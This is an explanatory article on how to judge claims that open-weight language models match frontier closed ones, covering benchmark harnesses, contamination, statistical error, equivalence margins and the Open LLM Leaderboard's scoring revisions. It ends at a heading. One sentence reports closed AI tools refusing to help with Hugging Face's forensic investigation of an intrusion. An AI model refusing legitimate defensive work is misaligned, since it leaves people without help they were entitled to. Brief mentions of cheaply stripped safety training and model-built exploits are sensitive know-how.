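# Judging claims that open AI models match the frontier

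## What it means for an open model to match the frontier

A language model is a program that produces text, including code, by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The frontier consists of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. Since 2023, developers and enthusiasts have often claimed that an open-weight model has reached it. Many of these claims proved overstated when other people tested the models. Others reflected real gains, and outside testers have sometimes underrated a good open model by running it incorrectly.

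### Weights and training

A language model passes its input through layers of simple processing units, and its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it smaller. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights therefore hold what the model has learned. Someone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on without asking its maker.

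An "open-weight" model is less open than an "open source" one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This makes claims about open-weight models harder to check, because outsiders usually cannot search the training data for test questions.

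Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that ChatGPT, a closed product, combines several models with filters, web access and other software. Comparing a bare set of weights with a product like this is partly a comparison of the software around the model.

Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of chosen material or with rewards for good answers. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training but can still change a model a great deal. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more fine-tuning. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs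 of a stronger "teacher". The student's developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights, so a company can distill a closed model by sending it a large number of requests.

### From a question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the harness is the software that gives the tasks to a model and marks the answers. For a multiple-choice question, the harness adds instructions and perhaps a few solved examples, then sends the prompt to the model with settings such as how long it may reason. It extracts the answer from the model's reply, often by searching for a letter in a set format, and compares it with the answer key. A model that picks the right option but words it in a way the harness does not recognize gets a zero for that question. The benchmark score is the average over all the questions.

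In a coding benchmark, the model receives a software project and a task. A scaffold (the tools, prompts and control loop that let a model work as an agent) allows it to read files, run commands and correct itself. When the model stops, the harness runs tests on the result. Developers commonly report "pass@1", the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt.

With so many settings, two testers can get different scores from the same model. In its October 2026 launch post on the Kimi blog, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for coding agents. Amazon ran the same model on the same benchmark and got 63.3% (*Introducing Amazon Ergo*, 2026). Such a gap can arise without cheating, because scores also vary by chance from run to run. If a benchmark has *n* tasks and a model solves a share *p* of them, this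 variation can give the score a standard error of as much as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 3.4 percentage points for 200 tasks and a 65% success rate. On a benchmark of that size, the 0.7 points by which K3.1 Pro trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Moonshot's table would not be evidence of a real difference, but its 7.5-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably would be.

Many headlines rely on an index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. This reduces the effect of any single test's oddities, but the result depends on which tests the index includes and how much each one counts.

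Contamination means that benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, appear in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. A held-out test uses tasks the developer could not have seen, because they are private or newer than the model.

### The leading models in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the strongest closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which uses the same scale over time. Fable 5.2 scored 368. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which a closed model had reached about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, led the American open-weight models with 323. Other leading closed models were Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 family and Google's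 Gemini 4 Argon, and another leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. These are all public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Model rankings change quickly. In mid-October, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called Meta's Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", but about six weeks later Ergo had passed it. Rankings also depend on the index used. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro is at best level with the older Claude Fable 5.1. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on the same firm's better-known Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58.

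The results Amazon published with Ergo show a larger discrepancy. Amazon ran these models on DeepSWE, a public software engineering benchmark, and on AI SWE, a private set of tasks from its own businesses. The figures are percentages of tasks solved in one attempt.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (public) | AI SWE (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
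| GLM-5.3 | open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 75.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | closed | 69.2 | 55.3 |

Every current closed model scores at least 13 points higher than every open one on the private tasks, although the DeepSWE column alone suggests that open models have caught up. Amazon is not a neutral source, since it sells a rival to Kimi and chose the tasks. It says it kept the tasks' data out of Ergo's training, but it had access to them, so we have only Amazon's word that the test is held out for Ergo. The two columns also don't show why the open models' scores drop on the private tasks. The cause could be contamination, training aimed at public benchmarks, or a private set that calls for skills in which these models are weaker. Still, the progress is real, as K3.1 Pro beats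 GPT-5.5, a leading closed model of the previous generation, on both tests.

### Who announces parity, and why

Developers have the plainest motive to claim parity. Moonshot wrote at launch that K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models", and it sells access to the model through its own API. It also reportedly plans to list its shares, and investors pay attention to its releases. The July release of Kimi K3 set off worry about the cost advantage of Chinese AI, according to *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews.com. The weights of K3.1 Pro were not yet public when Moonshot made its claim. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, objected that until they were, nobody outside the company could check the numbers. That is slightly overstated, because Artificial Analysis had already scored the model, but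 outsiders could not yet test the weights themselves. Moonshot released them in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms.

Giving a model away can also earn money indirectly. Meta's license for Muse Spark Open requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate separate terms, and Lambert writes that other developers use such clauses to get a share of the income when someone else hosts their model. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon offers Ergo through its own cloud service and is previewing a faster version on its own chips. Nvidia and AMD publish models that are tuned to their processors and serve partly as showcases for the hardware, according to a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, summarized in 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*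 (2026).

Hobbyists mostly stand to gain attention, which is scarce. According to the same summary, 85.6% of models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. A place at the top of a leaderboard is one of the few ways for an unknown person with a fine-tuned model to get noticed.

Organizations that run leaderboards benefit when people consult them, and a change in first place gives people a reason to look. Some also have a stake in openness. Hugging Face, for example, hosts the models it reports on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes in a survey of industry positions that Hugging Face favors open weights, as do Nvidia and Meta.

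Rankings make easy stories for the press. When the Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026, the model scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, and the headline of Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) presented it as the top open-weight model in the world. National pride can also shape coverage. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, treated Kimi K3 as a national achievement, though it did report that two American closed models ranked higher. Advocates of openness are also prone to overstatement. Mozilla used the heading "Open models caught up" directly above a statement that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points.

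Developers of closed models have an interest in their lead over open models looking large, because that gives customers a reason to pay their prices. They also have an interest in it looking small and shrinking, because that gives governments a reason to act against whoever is catching up.

### What depends on the answer

Buyers feel the consequences first. According to Willison, K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The price gap can be far larger. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a web page design test in which Z.ai's older GLM-5.2, with a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, with a list price of $50. A company whose work resembles that test wastes money on the closed model. If its work resembles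 Amazon's private tasks, choosing K3.1 Pro over Opus 5.5 leaves about 27 more tasks per hundred for someone else to finish. Buyers who want to keep data on their own hardware or customize a model may not need it to match the frontier.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act. The dispute over restricting them resumed in July 2026. According to 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on American press reports, OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers that Chinese companies could distill their models cheaply. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter against premature limits on open weights. It had 25 signatories at first, and OpenAI later joined them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario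 Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a general ban, but he supported action against large-scale distillation, limits on advanced chip exports to China, and safety tests for all powerful models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

Both sides of that dispute rely on an estimate of the gap. Regulators often consider marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a release adds to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If open-weight models truly equal closed ones, rules that bind only closed developers protect very little, because a user whom a closed model refuses can download an open one. Safety training offers weak protection after a download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that undid it in Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A Chinese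 model that truly matched the frontier would also be evidence that chip controls were not holding China's developers back much. Neither conclusion follows if a model only looks equal on public benchmarks.

Defenders against misuse need to know how long a dangerous ability will exist only in closed models. During that time, the developer can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Once people have copied an open model's weights, nobody can recall them. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts open models' lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Software makers therefore have roughly that long to find and fix weaknesses with the help of closed models before attackers can download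 a model that is as capable.

A general score is a poor guide to this interval. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot says it cut hacking material from the model's training before releasing the weights. The model may therefore be weaker at attacks than its rank suggests. Defenders use open models too. 字母榜 reports that when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by AI agents in 2026, some closed tools refused to help with the forensic work, and its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

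The first step in judging a claim of parity is to establish which model is said to equal which rival, at what, and when. The next is to check whether the score would hold up on a harder version of the benchmark and whether anyone else can reproduce it. The score may be misleading if test questions leaked into the training data, if the model was merged from the parameters of others or picked as the best of many tries, or if training was aimed at the test's format. Votes from an arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, are evidence of what people like. The remaining steps are to look at private or newly written tests, to test the abilities in which equal scores can hide a gap, and to express any remaining difference in months.

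## Stating exactly what is claimed

Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" would be hard to disprove because it doesn't specify the rivals or the tasks, and "approaches" could cover a gap of almost any size. A testable version might be that the K3.1 Pro weights released in November 2026 solve a share of Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks within three percentage points of the share solved by Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. Both models would get one attempt per task with the same scaffold and time limit, and a tester independent of both companies would run them in December 2026.

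Each part of that statement can change the verdict:

- **Model version.** Developers sell several models under similar names. People also often run compressed copies of open weights, which store each number less precisely and can perform worse than the original.
- **Rival and setting.** At launch K3.1 Pro ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index and below Claude Opus 5.5, so it was both ahead of and behind Anthropic. Many models also let the user choose how long they reason, and a rival on a low setting is easier to beat.
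- **Tasks.** In Amazon's results, K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on DeepSWE and trails it by 26.7 on the private tasks.
- **Tester.** A developer chooses which benchmarks to publish and how to run them.
- **Date.** Fable 5.2 has since overtaken Fable 5.1, so "ahead of Fable" is no longer true.

### Vicuna and Guanaco

Two claims from 2023 show what happens when these details are left out. In March of that year LMSYS, a group of researchers mostly from American universities, released Vicuna-13B. They had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model for about $300 on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. They claimed in the headline that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk leading to a note that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific".

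LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes the test, which had 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, helped write the questions and judged the answers. For each question, it compared two chatbots' answers side by side and scored each out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer better on 55% of the questions. The team also found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and mathematics, both of which were in the test.

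Guanaco followed in May, built with a method for fine-tuning a compressed model that made it possible to adapt the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on a single graphics processor. *QLoRA* (2023) reports that Guanaco-65B achieved 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the same 80 questions, again judged by GPT-4, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.4 points. GPT-4 tended to favor whichever answer came first, so the 99.3% is an average of 96.7% with ChatGPT's answer first and 101.9% with Guanaco's first. On a larger set of 953 questions, where GPT-4 only picked the better answer, ChatGPT came out very slightly ahead, but human raters preferred Guanaco on the original 80.

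*Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey published more than two years later, repeats the 99.3% without some of these qualifications. It names the set of questions but does not give the judge or the margin of error alongside the figure.

Even a precise ratio of judge scores would not be a share of capability, because a score out of ten has no meaningful zero. LLaMA-13B, the model Vicuna started from, had little ability to hold a conversation, yet it scored 513 out of a possible 800. If we count from 513 instead of zero, Vicuna's score relative to ChatGPT's drops from 92% to 69% (125 of the 180 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT). This is only an illustration, because the 513 comes from a separate comparison.

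The scale also compressed differences between the strongest models. In the Guanaco test, GPT-4 gave itself only 114.5% of ChatGPT's score, but the ratings computed from human preferences imply that people would pick GPT-4 over ChatGPT about 82% of the time. A model's score also depended on which model it was compared with. Vicuna's total was 638 when compared with ChatGPT, 655.5 with Google's Bard and 704 with Alpaca, a weaker model from Stanford. Finally, 80 questions can't reveal a weakness that none of them tests. For example, when asked to factorize 1833, Guanaco called it a prime number and then gave an incorrect factorization.

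### The imitation experiment

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and developers claimed near parity for several similar models at about the same time. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of training closed the gap. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on varying amounts of ChatGPT output. The largest dataset held about 150 million tokens, drawn from roughly 50,000 shared conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

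About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts that were not in the training data. For each prompt, they saw two answers without knowing which model wrote each, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers left out coding questions because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

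The researchers also gave the models three tests with known answers: MMLU (school and university subjects), HumanEval (programming), and Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia). Training on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations improved none of these scores, and more of this training sometimes lowered them.

| Model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT data | Data resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
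| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The last column comes from a second dataset of about 6,000 factual questions and answers. ChatGPT wrote them in the style of Natural Questions, working from a few examples. Training on this dataset closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B model and ChatGPT. So imitation could teach a narrow skill, though someone who saw only that score might have mistaken it for general progress. Starting from a larger LLaMA helped on every test, which suggested to the researchers that most of the gap came from pre-training.

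The raters missed this because the imitation models had copied ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time, nearly as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, both models explained how two machine learning algorithms differ, using an introduction, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the imitation model's was entirely wrong. A rater who doesn't know the subject can judge little except the form, and crowd workers may not take the time to check facts. Votes by the public have a similar weakness.

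The experiment covered small models and one simple kind of training. Gudibande and colleagues noted that better methods might do more, and later work showed that they could. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model, most of them step-by-step solutions. A version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), against 63.6% for OpenAI's closed o1-mini. These models were trained on R1's reasoning as well as its answers, and they started from much stronger base models than LLaMA. But R1 is open-weight, so this result doesn't show how far a developer can get by distilling a closed model.

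*how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and had grown since. Few developers publish their training data, so it is hard to tell how much distillation contributed to the open models' gains. The 2023 result is still useful for what it showed about the raters, but it is no reason to dismiss a distilled model today.

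### How much a score can vary by chance

The questions in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error given earlier, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), measures this variation for questions marked right or wrong. A full year's AIME, which developers often cite, has 30 questions. A model that gets 27 of them right has a *p* of 0.9 and a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or about 5.5 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

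A 95% confidence interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Here it would run from 79% to 101%, and the impossible upper end is a sign that the approximation fails near a perfect score. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives 74% to 97%.

A comparison of two models is even less certain, because both scores vary. If each score has a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7.7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question, which cancels out the variation they share because some questions are hard for every model. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 7.7 to 5.5 points.

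The true error can also be larger than the formula gives. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On a reading test called DROP, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Asking each question many times reduces the error from chance in the model's answers, but not the error from chance in the choice of questions.

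### "No significant difference" is not equality

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone cannot easily explain it. A small enough test will almost never show a significant difference, even between models that do differ, so a non-significant result does not show that two models are equal. People who report parity often assume that it does. Miller gives an invented example in which one model trails another by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark of 164 questions. The confidence interval runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead, so the difference is not significant, but the first model could still be seven points worse.

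In August 2026 Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, reported that Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on its coding tasks and the open-weight Kimi K3 in 57. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 if all the runs are treated as independent, so K3 could be anywhere from 11 points worse to 8 points better. This is good evidence that K3 is not far behind on these tasks, but it doesn't establish that the closed model is better or that the two are equal.

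To show equality, a tester has to decide beforehand on an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The tester then usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and calls the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. For a claim that an open model matches a closed one, only the lower end has to lie inside the margin, because the open model is allowed to be better. Under this rule, a small test no longer helps the person making the claim, because it produces an interval too wide to pass.

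Passing an equivalence test takes many questions. If two models each have a true success rate of 90% and the margin is three points, a tester who treats the two sets of answers as unrelated needs about 1,700 questions for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence in both directions. If the tester instead compares the models question by question, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed falls to about 860. With 30 questions, even identical scores could only establish that the models are within about 13 points of each other.

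Anyone claiming a match must set the margin before seeing the results, because it is easy to choose a convenient one afterwards. The lower end of Guanaco's interval was 94.9%, or 5.1 points short of ChatGPT. Guanaco would have failed with a margin of five points and passed with a margin of six, and passing would only have shown that GPT-4 gave the two models similar scores. A sensible margin depends on what users would notice. In Amazon's DeepSWE results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points more than GPT-5.5, a model of the previous generation, so a six-point margin there would be too generous for a claim about the frontier.

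### Ties on a saturated benchmark

On some benchmarks, a tie is almost inevitable. SvelteBench tests whether models can write website components with Svelte, a programming framework. It sends a model a prompt and runs automated tests on the component the model writes, according to Svelte Themes' *svelte-bench*. There are only nine components, some as simple as a counter or a "hello world" message. *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench*, a developer's blog post, reports that the model got full marks on all nine. A stronger model can't score higher, so SvelteBench can't measure any later progress.

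A weaker model can also match a frontier model's score. At least sixteen models score 100% on NC Bench's *Matches text*, a data extraction test with nine scenarios. They include GPT-5.4, a closed model from OpenAI, and Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google small enough to run on a laptop. The headline "Open model that runs on a laptop ties GPT-5.4" would be true, but the tie is very little evidence of how the two compare on anything harder.

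The standard error formula gives zero when *p* is 1, so it can't measure the uncertainty in a perfect score. A more useful measure is the lowest success rate that would still give a model a reasonable chance of a perfect score. A model that succeeds on 72% of such tasks would pass nine out of nine about 5% of the time. Two models with perfect scores could therefore differ by more than 25 points on a longer test of the same kind.

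Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems possible, which may be below 100% if some questions are faulty. They compared the first and fifth highest scores on 60 benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. That share depends heavily on how they estimated chance variation. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. They also sorted the benchmarks into five categories of saturation, and only 18% stayed in the same category when they used the real number of questions, though the ranking from most to least saturated changed little.

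If the questions are sound, saturation can also be good news, because it means models have mastered the task. A company that only needs the kind of data extraction tested in NC Bench's nine scenarios has some reason to try Gemma before paying for GPT-5.4.

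## What the Open LLM Leaderboard's revisions showed

Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, from 2023 to 2025 and learned several times how much a score depends on the harness. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, one of its teams had tried to compare some published models and found the announced scores almost impossible to reproduce. Some scores came without code, and many relied on prompts chosen to give the model its best chance. The leaderboard therefore tested every model on the same questions in the same order, using a harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. It had more than two million visitors within ten months.

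The leaderboard ranked only open models. To use it to argue that an open model had caught up with a closed one, people had to compare the open model's score with a figure published by the closed model's developer, which might have come from different software. A dispute in the leaderboard's first months showed how misleading such comparisons could be.

### One test, three sets of scores

In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored about 15 points lower on the leaderboard's version of MMLU than in Meta's own paper. MMLU consists of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that Meta had adapted the code of the test's creators, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face ran eight models through both, and through a third implementation, Stanford's HELM. All three used the same questions, with five solved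 examples before each one. Their prompts differed only in details, such as whether the word "Choices" came before the options, but they read the models' answers in quite different ways.

The original code looked at the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, and took the likeliest of the four as the answer. A model could get the point this way even if, left to itself, it would have written something else entirely, such as "Zygote". HELM used the text the model would actually produce, so "Zygote" earned nothing. EleutherAI's harness, in the version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of four complete answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". To get the probability of a whole answer, it added up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

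log P(answer) = log *p*(token 1) + log *p*(token 2) + …

Each token's probability depends on the question and on the tokens before it. Since every added logarithm is negative or zero, a long option tends to lose to a short one unless the harness corrects for length. The three methods gave these scores, in percent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
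| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, beat LLaMA 65B by 3.9 points on the harness but lost to it by 7.8 on the original code. Both results were MMLU scores, and neither came from cheating. The scores were also closer together on the harness, where 19 points separated the best model from the worst, compared with 38 on the original code. LLaMA 7B and Falcon 7B, for example, were nearly ten points apart on the original code but almost level on the harness. On the harness, even the weakest models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because a model that has not learned to link letters to options can still assign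 a higher probability to the wording of the right answer.

It isn't obvious which method is best. Hugging Face considered choosing the one that gave models the highest average score, which was the original code's. But restricting a model to four letters gives it a hint and may help weaker models too much, and developers of closed models do not always let outsiders see the probabilities. In the end, EleutherAI's volunteers rewrote the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face ran all the models again. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported scores from a method in which the model has to write the letter itself, and said this departed from the method used by the original code and the leaderboard.

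### DROP

At first the leaderboard used four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers). In November 2023 it added WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two words), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and DROP (questions about a Wikipedia passage that require counting, sorting or arithmetic). The lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier, wrote in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) that the original four mostly measured knowledge. DROP was attractive because models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

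Within weeks, Hugging Face noticed a problem with the DROP scores. Good models should do well on most tests, but the great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including some that ranked high on every other test. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* explains the faults.

DROP scores an answer by how far its words overlap with those of the answer key. If *P* is the share of the model's words that are in the key, and *R* is the share of the key's words that are in the model's answer, the score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). In one example, the key was "10". The model wrote "10", then two line breaks, then the start of a new passage about a census. It added the passage because it was continuing the pattern of the solved examples in the prompt, which each had a passage, a question and an answer. The harness ended the output only at the first full stop.

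Before comparing the model's output with the key, the harness rewrote numbers in a standard form, so the key became "10.0". But it did not treat a line break as a gap between words, so it read the model's "10" and the word after it as a single item that was not a number, and left the 10 unchanged. The two texts then had no words in common, and the model scored zero. Even if the harness had recognized the number, only one of the seven words it kept from the output would have been correct. *P* would have been 1/7 and *R* would have been 1, for a score of 25 out of 100 on a question the model had answered correctly.

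Stopping at the first full stop also cut off every decimal answer, so a model about to write 12.25 got only as far as 12. Hugging Face examined five models closely with Zeno, a team that makes evaluation tools, and none of them got any decimal answers right. The stopping rule hurt Falcon 180B and Mistral 7B badly, while Yi 34B did well, so the differences between their DROP scores partly reflected how each model ended its answers.

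Hugging Face withdrew DROP instead of repairing it. Cutting the saved answers at the first line break made the DROP scores consistent with those on the other tests, but it could not recover decimals that the harness had already cut short. Hugging Face estimated that it would need to run more than half of the examples again. The whole autumn update had already taken a year of GPU time according to the announcement, or eight years according to the later post. A proper repair would also have required a new way to score the test, because the harness had followed DROP's official code closely.

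### New tests in 2024

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the remaining six tests. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA had appeared in data that developers used for fine-tuning. These leaks may have affected the models' scores more than their ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.997 between a standard leaderboard and one with questions reworded to control for leaks.

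Some of the old tests were also faulty. MMLU contained wrong answers, and on GSM8K the harness stopped reading at the first colon, which penalized models that wrote out long workings. Errors in the answer key can also hide a real gap between two strong models, because if both lose most of their points to questions with faulty keys, they look equal whatever their real error rates are. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) reports that Meta's open-weight Llama 405B and Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a cleaned version that researchers published in 2025.

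The second version of the leaderboard used these tests:

| Test | Tasks |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | a harder MMLU with ten options per question, reviewed by experts |
| GPQA | PhD-level science questions, with restricted access to limit leaks |
| MuSR | puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries |
| MATH, Level 5 | the hardest problems from a set of competition mathematics |
| IFEval | instructions that software can check, such as including a given word |
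| BBH | 23 tasks on which earlier models did worse than people |

### Rescaling from chance to maximum

Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the results. A model that guesses gets about 25% on a four-option test and about 0% on one where it has to write the answer, so a raw average gives credit for guessing on some tests and not on others. The second version put every test on a scale on which chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100:

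rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (100 − chance)

On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes 100 × (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 20. With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, chance is 10%, so the same raw score becomes 33.3.

The 20 is the percentage of questions a model can answer without guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of the questions and guesses at random on the other 80%. It gets a quarter of those right, which adds 20 points, for a raw score of 40%. The formula removes the points gained by guessing, which leaves 20. But a model that knows the same 20% and answers "I don't know" to the rest has a raw score of 20%, which is below chance and becomes zero after rescaling. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that the tests in the leaderboard's second version generally gave no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wanted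 a high rank had no reason to train a model to say it.

Rescaling can reverse a ranking. In Hugging Face's example, one model scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options, while another scores 10 and 40. The first model has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing scores 50 on the two-option test, so neither model has shown any real ability there. If we count the below-chance 40 as zero, the second model has the higher rescaled average, 5 to 2.

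The formula also stretches differences by a third on a four-option test. If an open model gets 45% and a closed one 50%, the open model is 5 points behind on the raw scale, with 90% of the closed model's score. After rescaling, it is 6.7 points behind, with 80% of the closed model's score. Both descriptions are correct, but mixing the two scales distorts the gap. The leaderboard gave Llama 3 70B Instruct 4.92 on GPQA, which has four options, so its raw score was about 28.7%. That was still a poor result, but anyone who compared the 4.92 with a closed model's raw percentage would have overstated the gap by almost 24 points.

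### Which models rose and fell

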